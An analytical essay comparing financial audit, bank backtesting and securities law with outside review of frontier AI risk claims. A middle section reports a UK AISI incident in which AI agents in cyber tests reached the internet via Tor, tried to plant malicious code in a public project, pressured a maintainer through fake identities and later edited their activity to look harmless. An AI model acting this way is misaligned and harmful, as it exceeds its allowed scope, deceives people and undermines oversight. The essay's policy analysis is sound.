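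An audit opinion promises reasonable assurance, but in a substantial share of inspected audits, the auditor had not done enough work to justify it. The public can learn about such failures because official inspectors can open auditors' files and companies must publicly correct material errors. Nobody inspects the files of METR or other AI evaluators, so nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate for them. An evaluator that missed something in half of its reviews might look as reliable as one that missed nothing.

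### Who pays, and who can stop publication

Companies pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep the client happy. US law reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Since 2002, independent directors on the audit committee have hired the auditor, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts. The lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years, and the audit firm may not sell the client most kinds of consulting or accept a fee that depends on the result.

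AI evaluators have few such rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient reviewer, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the developer.

A reviewer may also depend on the developer for permission to publish. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which could redact sensitive information from METR's review of the February report and had a general right to veto the review's publication. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, made no redactions and let a critical review appear, which counts in its favor. Still, readers cannot learn much from the absence of bad reviews if developers can block them. METR wants future agreements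 to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test internal models and read their reasoning. According to METR, the companies could approve which nonpublic evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated in its summary that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted text and judged whether each kind of redaction was reasonable. Statements like these let readers tell whether an omission would have changed the reviewer's conclusions.

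Even a fully independent reviewer needs rules to apply, and frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of accounting or auditing standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modeled on the PCAOB, that would submit its standards for government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would supply some of these rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its original text provides for two separate kinds of outside review.

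| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
| Reviewer | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | An organization licensed by the Commerce Department |
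| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

The compliance audit covers what can best be checked against records. The verifier's task is much harder, because the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No existing test can establish which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

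Although the bill does not ask for an opinion on individual threshold claims, a verifier would have to form a view on them, since safeguards that are adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for a stronger one. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limits on that access. The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not veto it, but the public would get a redacted copy. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report this, which partly addresses the problem of opinions going out of date.

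The bill lets developers pay for their compliance audits but bans fees that depend on the result. It leaves the detailed rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to the Commerce Department. Each applicant for a verifier's license would propose its own tests and methods, and the department would grant the license only if it found every part of the plan adequate. Letting applicants propose their own methods makes sense in a field without agreed ones, but a developer could then pick the licensed verifier whose methods suited it best. The department could revoke a license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

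Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. By contrast, investors can sue an auditor over errors in the audited accounts in a prospectus. Without some protection, few organizations might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, which leaves the fear of losing a license as the main incentive to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues also favor protecting auditors, but only if they follow established best practice.

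Germer (2026) criticizes the bill on different grounds in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Accounting Today. Germer calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An auditor who arrives a year later can check only what the developer chose to write down.

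### Audit mandates in December 2026

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on keeping AI models contained. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

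On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported the bill's proposal for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill.

Much of the argument is about state powers. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this provision was meant to address. California's law makes large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to commission an audit. A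 federal law on the July model would therefore have given California audits that its own law does not require, while preventing the state from adding stricter ones.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* counts it as one of three serious bills on frontier AI. The others are the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

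Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But Congress has not yet settled what these auditors must examine, what access they should have, or what their opinion must cover.

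## Checking the claim against later events

Auditors sign a company's accounts before anyone knows how accurate the estimates in them are. For a year ending in December, they usually sign in February or March, when many customers have not yet paid and many borrowers have neither repaid nor defaulted. Over the next year or two, anyone who kept the accounts can compare most of these estimates with actual payments. An AI evaluator also judges in advance, but often nothing happens afterwards that could show whether the judgment was right.

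### A $100 receivable

Suppose a company sells $100 of goods on credit to several customers in December. From experience, it expects about 5% of such debts to go unpaid, so it records a bad-debt allowance of $5. The sales add $95 to that year's income (ignoring the cost of the goods). The next year, the company collects $92 and gives up on the other $8. The allowance covers $5 of this loss, and the remaining $3 is an expense in the second year.

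| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash collected | $0 | $92 | $92 |
| Income reported | $95 | −$3 | $92 |
| Income with perfect foresight | $92 | $0 | $92 |
| Error | +$3 | −$3 | $0 |

The total over both years would have been $92 whatever allowance the company had chosen. With a $20 allowance, it would have reported $80 in the first year and a gain of $12 in the second.

Accountants call such entries accruals, because they record income or expenses in a different period from the cash. In *The Fundamental Tradeoff between the Timing Benefits and Timing Costs of Accrual Accounting*, Dichev (2025) argues that errors in accruals are errors of timing. Accruals reverse, so over the life of a transaction total income equals total cash under any accounting method, with a few exceptions such as some pay in stock options. Manipulation reverses just as honest mistakes do. A manager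 who sets the allowance too low to raise this year's profit lowers next year's by the same amount. A growing company can delay the visible effect, because each year's new receivables are larger than the old ones that customers pay off. The correction also comes too late for an investor who bought shares because of the $95.

Dichev contrasts these errors with weather forecasters' errors, which do not reverse later. But if a forecaster predicts 20 degrees and the thermometer shows 14 the next day, anyone can measure the error. An error in a threshold claim also does not reverse, and there is usually no later measurement to reveal it.

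### How well estimates match cash

Dechow and Dichev (2002), in *The Quality of Accruals and Earnings*, used cash to grade companies' estimates. For each company, they fitted this equation to several years of accounts:

*ΔWC(t) = b₀ + b₁·CFO(t−1) + b₂·CFO(t) + b₃·CFO(t+1) + e(t)*

ΔWC is the change in working capital, which consists mainly of receivables and inventory minus short-term bills. CFO is the cash flow from operations in the previous year, the same year and the next. The residual, *e*, is the part of the change that these cash flows don't explain. If a company's residuals vary widely from year to year, its accruals are a poor guide to its cash. In the average company, cash flows explained a little under half of the variation in ΔWC. Companies whose accruals matched their cash flows more closely had more persistent earnings, meaning that one year's profit was a better predictor of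 the next year's.

The measure is rough. *Discussion of the quality of accruals and earnings* (McNichols, 2002), a reply published alongside it, reported evidence of measurement error in the equation. The measure also covers only items that turn into cash within about a year. Dichev suspects that errors across all kinds of accruals, including long-term ones such as pensions, could be ten times as large.

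Insurers provide a more exact comparison. US state regulators require property and casualty insurers to report their first estimate of each year's losses, every later revision for nine years, and the payments made so far. Dichev and two colleagues have assembled 18,105 such observations for car liability insurance, from reports filed between 1996 and 2024. One of the insurers, Island Insurance Company, first estimated its losses from 2015 accidents at about $7.42 million. It cut the estimate to $6.76 million a year later, then raised it to $7.46 million by 2020. The first estimate was within 1% of the 2020 figure, although it had looked almost 10% too high after a year. Because a revised figure is still an estimate, only the payments can settle how accurate the first one was.

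A frontier developer could publish a similar table, showing the risk rating it gave each model at release and the rating it would give that model now. No US law requires one. The closest example so far came in August 2026, when Anthropic corrected its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons after discovering the gap in its classifiers.

### Ten bad days in 250

Some financial figures are probabilistic, so a single outcome can't confirm or refute them. Suppose a bank's risk model gives a 99% daily loss limit of $10 million, meaning that the bank should lose more than that on only 1% of days. A loss of $12 million tomorrow would not prove the model wrong, since such losses should happen occasionally. But over a year of about 250 trading days, the bank should exceed the limit about 2.5 times. If it exceeds the limit 15 times, the model is almost certainly faulty.

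Backtesting compares past predictions of risk with the losses that followed. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, published a version of this test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). The current version, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, sorts banks into three zones by the number of days on which losses exceeded the predicted limit.

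| Days over the limit, out of 250 | Zone | Multiplier applied to the model's risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the supervisor may forbid use of the model |

The multiplier helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, so a bank in the red zone can be required to hold a third more than a bank in the green zone.

The test can be wrong in both directions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* puts a correct model's chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck at about 11%, and its chance of reaching the red zone at less than 1 in 1,000. A bank that exceeds its limit on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone and only a 3% chance of reaching the red, so supervisors often miss a doubling of the risk even with 250 results a year. If the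 bank exceeds its limit on 5% of days, its chance of reaching the red zone is about 80%. The Committee added an amber zone because it concluded that no single cutoff would both pass good models and reject bad ones.

The rules address missing data, a problem that also arises with AI. If a bank cannot produce the loss or the limit for a given day, that day counts as an exceedance, so poor records count against the bank. When Anthropic's classifiers were off on its feedback platforms, the setting that turned them off also stopped the logging, and the empty log looked like a good result.

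Banks buy and sell all day, so the portfolio that makes the loss differs slightly from the one the model assessed. Banks must therefore also calculate what they would have lost if they had kept the previous evening's holdings. The Committee uses a one-day limit partly because holdings change too much over longer periods for the comparison to be meaningful.

Developers could check some of their claims against later events. If a developer claimed that its monitors miss no more than 1% of harmful actions of a certain kind, staff could plant 250 examples a year and count the misses. But this would test a safeguard, and a threshold claim is about what the model could do without one.

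### Warnings that a company may fail

Auditors must also consider whether a company can stay in business for roughly another year, and if they have substantial doubt, they add a going-concern warning to their opinion. This judgment resembles a threshold claim more closely than an audited figure does, because it concerns an uncommon and harmful future event, and readers are reassured when there is no warning.

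Auditors' going-concern warnings have a poor record. Ryu and Clifton, in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, examined 462 US companies that went bankrupt between 1990 and early 2020. Auditors had warned about 227 of them, or 49.1%, in opinions filed about 15 months or less before the bankruptcy. The four largest audit firms gave warnings in 42.9% of their cases and smaller firms in 61.7%. Among the most recent bankruptcies, the large firms' rate fell to 26.5%, though that is only 9 of 34 companies.

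In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman used Dutch data to examine false alarms as well as bankruptcies that came without a warning. Of 572 bankruptcies from 2012 to 2020 among organizations subject to compulsory audits, only 62 had an audit opinion on file for the year before the failure, and 39 of those opinions contained no warning. Auditors issued 2,716 warnings for the years 2012 to 2018, and about 92% of the organizations that received them had not gone bankrupt within 36 months of the balance sheet date.

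These numbers understate how well auditors did. A company that avoids bankruptcy by refinancing its debts may have been in real danger when the auditor warned of it. About 0.3% of audited Dutch organizations went bankrupt each year, or roughly 1% over three years, compared with 8% of those that had received a warning. Organizations that received a warning were therefore about eight times as likely as usual to go bankrupt. Ryu and Clifton also point out that the standards do not make auditors responsible for predicting the future, so a company's collapse after a clean opinion does not prove that the auditor did bad work.

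Public records also omit some warnings. In June 2014, Deloitte privately told the management of Mexx, a clothing company, that the company's survival was in doubt, according to a report that Bosman cites from Mexx's insolvency proceedings. Mexx went bankrupt the following March, having filed only unaudited accounts for 2013. Someone who scored Deloitte only on its published opinions would not know about the warning.

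A warning can also change the outcome. Lenders who read one may withdraw their money and cause the failure it predicted, although Bosman thinks this effect is small across the Dutch economy. A warning about AI instead makes the predicted harm less likely, because a developer that concludes its model has crossed a threshold adds safeguards. If no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the conclusion was a false alarm or the safeguards worked.

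Bosman and Ryu and Clifton could count hits and misses because bankruptcies are public, dated and fairly common. Nobody could make such a count for threshold claims, because the severe harms they concern are so rare.

### Figures that settle late or never

Some items in a company's accounts are not settled in cash for decades. Suppose an employer owes a pension payment of $1 million in 40 years. If it assumes that its investments will earn 5% a year, it reports a debt of about $142,000 today. If it assumes 4%, the debt is about $208,000, nearly 50% more. By the time the payment is due, the managers and auditors who chose the rate will have retired. But companies must disclose each year how much the total has changed because they revised their assumptions or because events differed from them, which gives readers some evidence of whether the estimates are drifting.

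Thinly traded assets raise a similar problem. An owner of shares in a private company may have to report their value every quarter without a market price, and might not sell them for ten years. The eventual sale price reflects everything that happened in those years, so it is weak evidence of whether the first valuation was reasonable. Goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its separate assets, never turns into an identifiable payment.

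Even banks report a figure about as hard to test as a catastrophe estimate. International rules set the capital that many large banks hold against loan losses at a level meant to be enough in 999 years out of 1,000. No bank has a record long enough to check this. Supervisors instead check the inputs, such as the share of a certain class of borrower that defaults in a year, for which new data arrive all the time.

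So cash is a weaker test of financial figures than the $100 receivable suggests. But the accounts that contain long-dated figures also contain many that can be checked sooner. If a company's bad-debt allowance turns out too low five years running, an investor has reason to doubt its pension estimates too. The public has no comparable record of quickly settled risk claims to help it judge a developer's longer-term ones.

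### Why threshold claims rarely settle

Suppose a developer claimed that the chance of a catastrophe involving its models was below 1 in 1,000 a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to support this claim at 95% confidence. Four years without one would rule out only annual risks above about 53%. Pooling the records of ten developers would cut the 3,000 years to 300, but only if their risks were equal and independent. They may not be independent, because developers train models in similar ways and face the same attackers.

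Later events can hardly ever confirm a claim of very low risk, but a single catastrophe could quickly discredit it. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of a catastrophe in the first four years would be about 0.4%, so one in that period would be strong evidence against the claim. In practice, even this evidence would be open to argument, because developers rate risks as "low" or "very low" without publishing a probability.

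Safeguards remove much of the remaining evidence. A claim that a model could not help a novice make a weapon is about the model's ability, but if classifiers block every dangerous question, the absence of an attack shows at most that the model and its classifiers together were safe enough. The clearest natural test would be a long period in which many people used the model without safeguards, which safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Anthropic's feedback platforms accidentally came close to such a test. The company found no clear misuse there, which could mean either that its models were of little use to an attacker or that no attacker was present.

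Developers also replace their models quickly. If a developer releases a more capable model every four months, each one builds up only four months of experience before the next replaces it. METR counted the months that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use as evidence that it was safe, but those months provided little evidence about Mythos Preview, which already existed. The Basel Committee avoids comparing forecasts and losses over longer periods because a bank's holdings change, and the change from one model to the next is larger than most changes in a portfolio.

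When harm does occur, tracing it to a model is difficult. A bank learns of a trading loss from its own books the same day. Someone who attacks a company's network may have used three AI models, one of them running on their own computer with no logs that anyone else can see, plus ordinary hacking tools. The victim sees only the damage, while the developer has only the conversations, which may be spread over several accounts and worded innocently. Even with both sets of records, investigators would have to decide whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

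### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Most of the events that have tested developers' claims so far happened during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most striking one, which took place at the institute.

The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. As usual in its tests of this kind, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

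In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

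Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, since agents also acted this way when their instructions were correct.

The incident is strong evidence that a model can behave like this without prompting, but much weaker evidence of how often it would. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and apparently misbehaved in nine of them, about 21%. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, whereas the Basel calculation assumes that trading days are. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

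AISI also could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. When someone publicly challenged its proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but it might have done the same if it had believed the whole exercise was fictional.

A discovery like this tends to prompt a search for others. By early August, the institute had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched its own archive after four separate incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Anthropic reported that the search found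 the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the four again is a useful check that the method works, but the search could still have missed cases unlike them.

### From "very low" to "low"

These incidents did affect a published risk claim. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model tampering with the systems of an organization that relies on it, as "very low". In an April report, it called the risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models". It had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

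Anthropic received bad news, revised its estimate and said why, as a bank does when it raises its reserve after some borrowers miss payments. But the ratings have no published values, so readers can't calculate how much the incidents changed the estimate, or how many more it would take to reach the next rating.

In Anthropic's view, the incidents did not refute the earlier rating. According to Webull, the company said that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but that it had chosen the more cautious rating because it was uncertain. An auditor would recognize that choice as prudent, but it means that the published rating depends partly on how cautious the company was at the time.

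The incidents did little to test the threshold claims. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), cyberattacks are not among the four dangers that Anthropic's policy requires it to rate, but they account for more of the changes in the August report than anything else. The area with the most events therefore has no formal rating to test, while there have been hardly any events to test the biological weapons thresholds, on which Anthropic has published hundreds of pages.

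### Testing old models again

A developer can check whether it underestimated a model by retesting the same stored weights with better methods, without waiting for later events. This resembles the Basel calculation that holds a bank's portfolio fixed, since the model stays the same and only the testing improves. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, so those weights should remain available for retesting.

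Researchers have found released models to be more capable than they first appeared. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for a model OpenAI had already released raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Anyone could have typed those words on the day of the release. More recently, AISI's estimates of hacking ability also rose with larger token budgets.

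Neither result overturned a particular threshold claim, which would require a retest using the developer's original dangerous-capability test and threshold. Suppose a model scored 34% in March against a threshold of 50%, and the same weights score 57% in November with a new scaffold. The model has crossed the threshold, and the danger to the public in November is the same whether or not the March claim was wrong. Whether it was wrong depends on when the scaffold became available. If competent attackers already had something similar in March, the developer made the kind of error that requires a company to restate its accounts. If somebody invented it in September, the March claim may have been reasonable at the time, and the developer has a new fact to act on.

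Such retests would also give developers a track record. After twenty of them, a reader could see whether a company's first scores typically rise by 2 points or by 20, and add that much to its next first score. Analysts use an insurer's old loss estimates in roughly this way. Retests would still measure only what a model can do in a test, not whether novices would use the ability. Once models score near the maximum on a test, repeating it adds no information.

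### Incident reports in place of cash

Unpaid suppliers expose bills a company has left out of its accounts. Hardly anyone can expose omissions from AI risk claims in the same way, and lawmakers have tried to partly make up for this by requiring developers to report incidents.

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will allow large developers 72 hours. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious damage to health or property.

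These periods are short by the standards of financial reporting, where a restatement can take months. The definitions limit the reports more than the deadlines do. In California, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
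- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of the 2026 events that taught outsiders something would probably fall outside this list. The agent in the British tests deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic's missing classifiers were a failure of controls that led to no known injury. If a model helped a criminal steal $20 million from a hospital without harming patients, the theft would be far below the catastrophic level. If classifiers stopped a competent attacker halfway through planning a weapon, the developer would not have to report it, although few events would be better evidence of the model's capabilities. Because the gravest harms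 are so rare, near misses like these are most of the available evidence, but California requires developers to report them only if the model deceived its developer.

The duty to report also depends on the developer discovering the incident. AISI noticed the agents because one of them used Tor, three days after the earliest action it later identified. A developer that monitors little of its traffic will find few incidents to report, so a low count may reflect either safe models or poor monitoring. The Basel rule would treat the unmonitored days as failures, but no AI law does.

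To compare incidents with a risk claim, readers would also need to know how much people had used the model, because three incidents in a thousand uses imply a much higher risk than three in a billion. SB 53 does not require developers to report the number of uses, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the reports, so readers will not be able to match an incident to the system card of the model involved.

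## How securities law protects forward-looking statements

Investors who lost money can sue a company whose claim turns out to be wrong, but US securities law is much more lenient about failed forecasts than about wrong figures. A company has misstated a fact if it reports $5 million of cash when it has $2 million, whereas one that forecasts a $5 million profit and earns $2 million has usually done nothing unlawful. Since 1995, a statute has protected many such forecasts from lawsuits.

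Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act because many of its members thought investors were bringing too many frivolous suits. A typical complaint quoted a company's optimistic forecast, pointed to the disappointing result and alleged fraud. Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress (Securities Litigation Reform)* (1996), a law firm's note on the new Act, explains that many companies had avoided making forecasts because of the potential liability. The Act therefore created a safe harbor for forecasts. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says such rules aim to encourage companies acting in good faith to publish projections "without fear of open-ended liability".

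### Two routes to protection

The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* defines forward-looking statements to include projections of financial items such as revenue and earnings, management's plans and objectives, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. The safe harbor protects the company, its officers, directors and employees, and any outside reviewer the company hires to assess a forecast. A parallel section covers suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the basis of most securities fraud claims.

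Suppose a software company forecasts revenue of $500 million for next year. Its largest customer then leaves, revenue comes to only $400 million, the share price falls and investors sue. The company can avoid liability in either of two ways:

- Warning: it identified the forecast as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result materially different. "One customer provides 20% of our revenue, and its contract expires in June" would probably qualify. "Results may vary with economic conditions" probably would not.
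- Lack of knowledge: the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. If the company itself issued the forecast, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

| | Executives did not know the forecast was false | Executives knew |
|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | Protected | Protected if the two routes are true alternatives |
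| Generic warning or none | Protected | Not protected |

An executive who issued the forecast without asking whether the customer would renew might have been reckless, but recklessness does not meet the requirement of actual knowledge. For statements of present fact, however, federal courts generally accept serious recklessness as enough for fraud. A company can be liable for even an innocent misstatement of a material fact in the registration statement for a share sale.

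The warning route also lets a judge compare the forecast with the warning and dismiss the suit before investors have seen any internal emails.

### What the safe harbor leaves out

The statute applies only in a "private action", so the SEC can still bring an enforcement case over a forecast that investors could not sue over. A company also loses the protection for three years after certain criminal convictions, or after a government case ends in an order finding that it broke the antifraud rules.

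The safe harbor also excludes any forward-looking statement in financial statements prepared under generally accepted accounting principles. Congress separated the accounts, which auditors can check against common rules, from projections, which they usually cannot. But whether a number is protected depends on where it appears as well as how certain it is. A bank's $20 million reserve for loan losses is largely a prediction, yet it has no safe harbor because it is part of the accounts. If the bank's chief executive told analysts to expect $20 million of loan losses next year, the statement could qualify. One justification is that investors have more reason to rely on the reserve, because accounting rules limit how the bank may calculate it and an auditor has tested it.

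The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), including Anthropic's in November. Companies new to the market have no public record of past forecasts that investors could compare with results. But Amanda Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC that because of this exclusion, management makes almost no public projections in IPOs, which hurts investors.

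A doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which judges developed before the Act, still gives companies going public some protection. Under it, sufficiently specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. In 1993, a federal appeals court relied on the doctrine to reject a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but had also explained in detail why the casino might not.

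The SEC can narrow the exclusions by rule, without a new act of Congress. In May 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced that the agency was preparing recommendations to modernize IPOs, and he criticized the rules on what companies may say during an IPO, according to Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026).

### Dividing a sentence between present and future

Companies often combine a fact and a forecast in one sentence. Stone & Webster, an engineering company, repeatedly stated that it "has on hand and has access to sufficient sources of funds" for its anticipated needs. "Has on hand" describes the present, while "anticipated needs" is a prediction.

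Suppose the company had meant that it held $100 million and expected to need $80 million. If it did hold $100 million but later needed $130 million, only the prediction was wrong, and the safe harbor could apply. If it held just $20 million when it spoke, the statement about the present was false, and a warning about future needs would be no defense. Investors alleged that the company was already severely short of cash when it made the statement, and the appeals court held that the safe harbor did not cover that kind of error. Another court reached the same result when Tellabs, a maker of telecommunications equipment, described sales of one product as "still going strong", because the phrase described current sales as well as implying that they would continue.

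Judge Fletcher (2017), in *In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, cited both cases and followed five other federal appeals courts in dividing mixed statements this way. Quality Systems sold software for medical records. On 17 May 2012, its chief executive repeated a forecast that earnings per share would grow by 20% to 25% in the fiscal year that had begun in April, and told analysts that the "pipeline" of prospective sales kept growing. In July, the company disclosed that earnings per share for the April-June quarter were 19% lower than a year before, and its shares fell by about a third. Investors alleged that executives had seen the decline all along in live sales data.

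The court had to assume these allegations were true, because the case had not reached trial. It held that the safe harbor did not cover the claims about the pipeline, because they were statements of present fact. The forecast lost its protection too, because executives had used the pipeline to support it. The court thought almost no warning would have been adequate unless it admitted that the pipeline claims were false.

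On 14 May, three days before that call, the chief financial officer had reaffirmed the same forecast at a conference without mentioning the pipeline. The company maintained that it had shown a slide there with a 372-word warning listing 18 risk factors. Assuming that it had, the court found the warning sufficient, so the forecast was protected at the conference but not on the call.

Quality Systems (2018) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it forced companies to admit falsity to use the safe harbor. The objection has some force because a company that believes its own facts cannot warn that they are false. Investors can therefore defeat a defense based on warnings early in a case by plausibly alleging that a supporting fact was untrue. But Quality Systems could have avoided the problem by giving the forecast alone, as its chief financial officer did, or by describing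 the pipeline accurately.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

Some statements about the present are also uncertain. "We believe we are obeying the law" is less definite than a cash balance. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, expressed beliefs of this kind in a registration statement. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well. The funds did not argue that Omnicare had lied about what it believed.

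The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion it stated, or if the sentence contains a false fact. For instance, "we believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" is partly false if there is no patent.

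An opinion can also mislead by omission. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal filing will probably assume that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it consulted no lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence could mislead them even if the managers sincerely believed it. But a company need not disclose every doubt. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, gave the example of a practice that six senior lawyers approve and one junior lawyer doubts. Leaving out the junior lawyer's view does not make the opinion misleading, even if that lawyer was right.

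Investors who sue on this ground must identify specific facts about what the company did or did not investigate, or what it knew. Kagan called this "no small task". A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* describes how the test now applies to fraud claims as well as registration statements, though in fraud claims investors must also prove a guilty state of mind.

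Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the test too broad. He thought someone who relies on an expert assumes the expert did as much research as the expert considered necessary, not as much as a court might later consider reasonable. He contrasted legal compliance with the sentence "we believe that the corporation has $5,000,000 cash on hand". No company would write this, because management is expected to know its cash balance and can state it.

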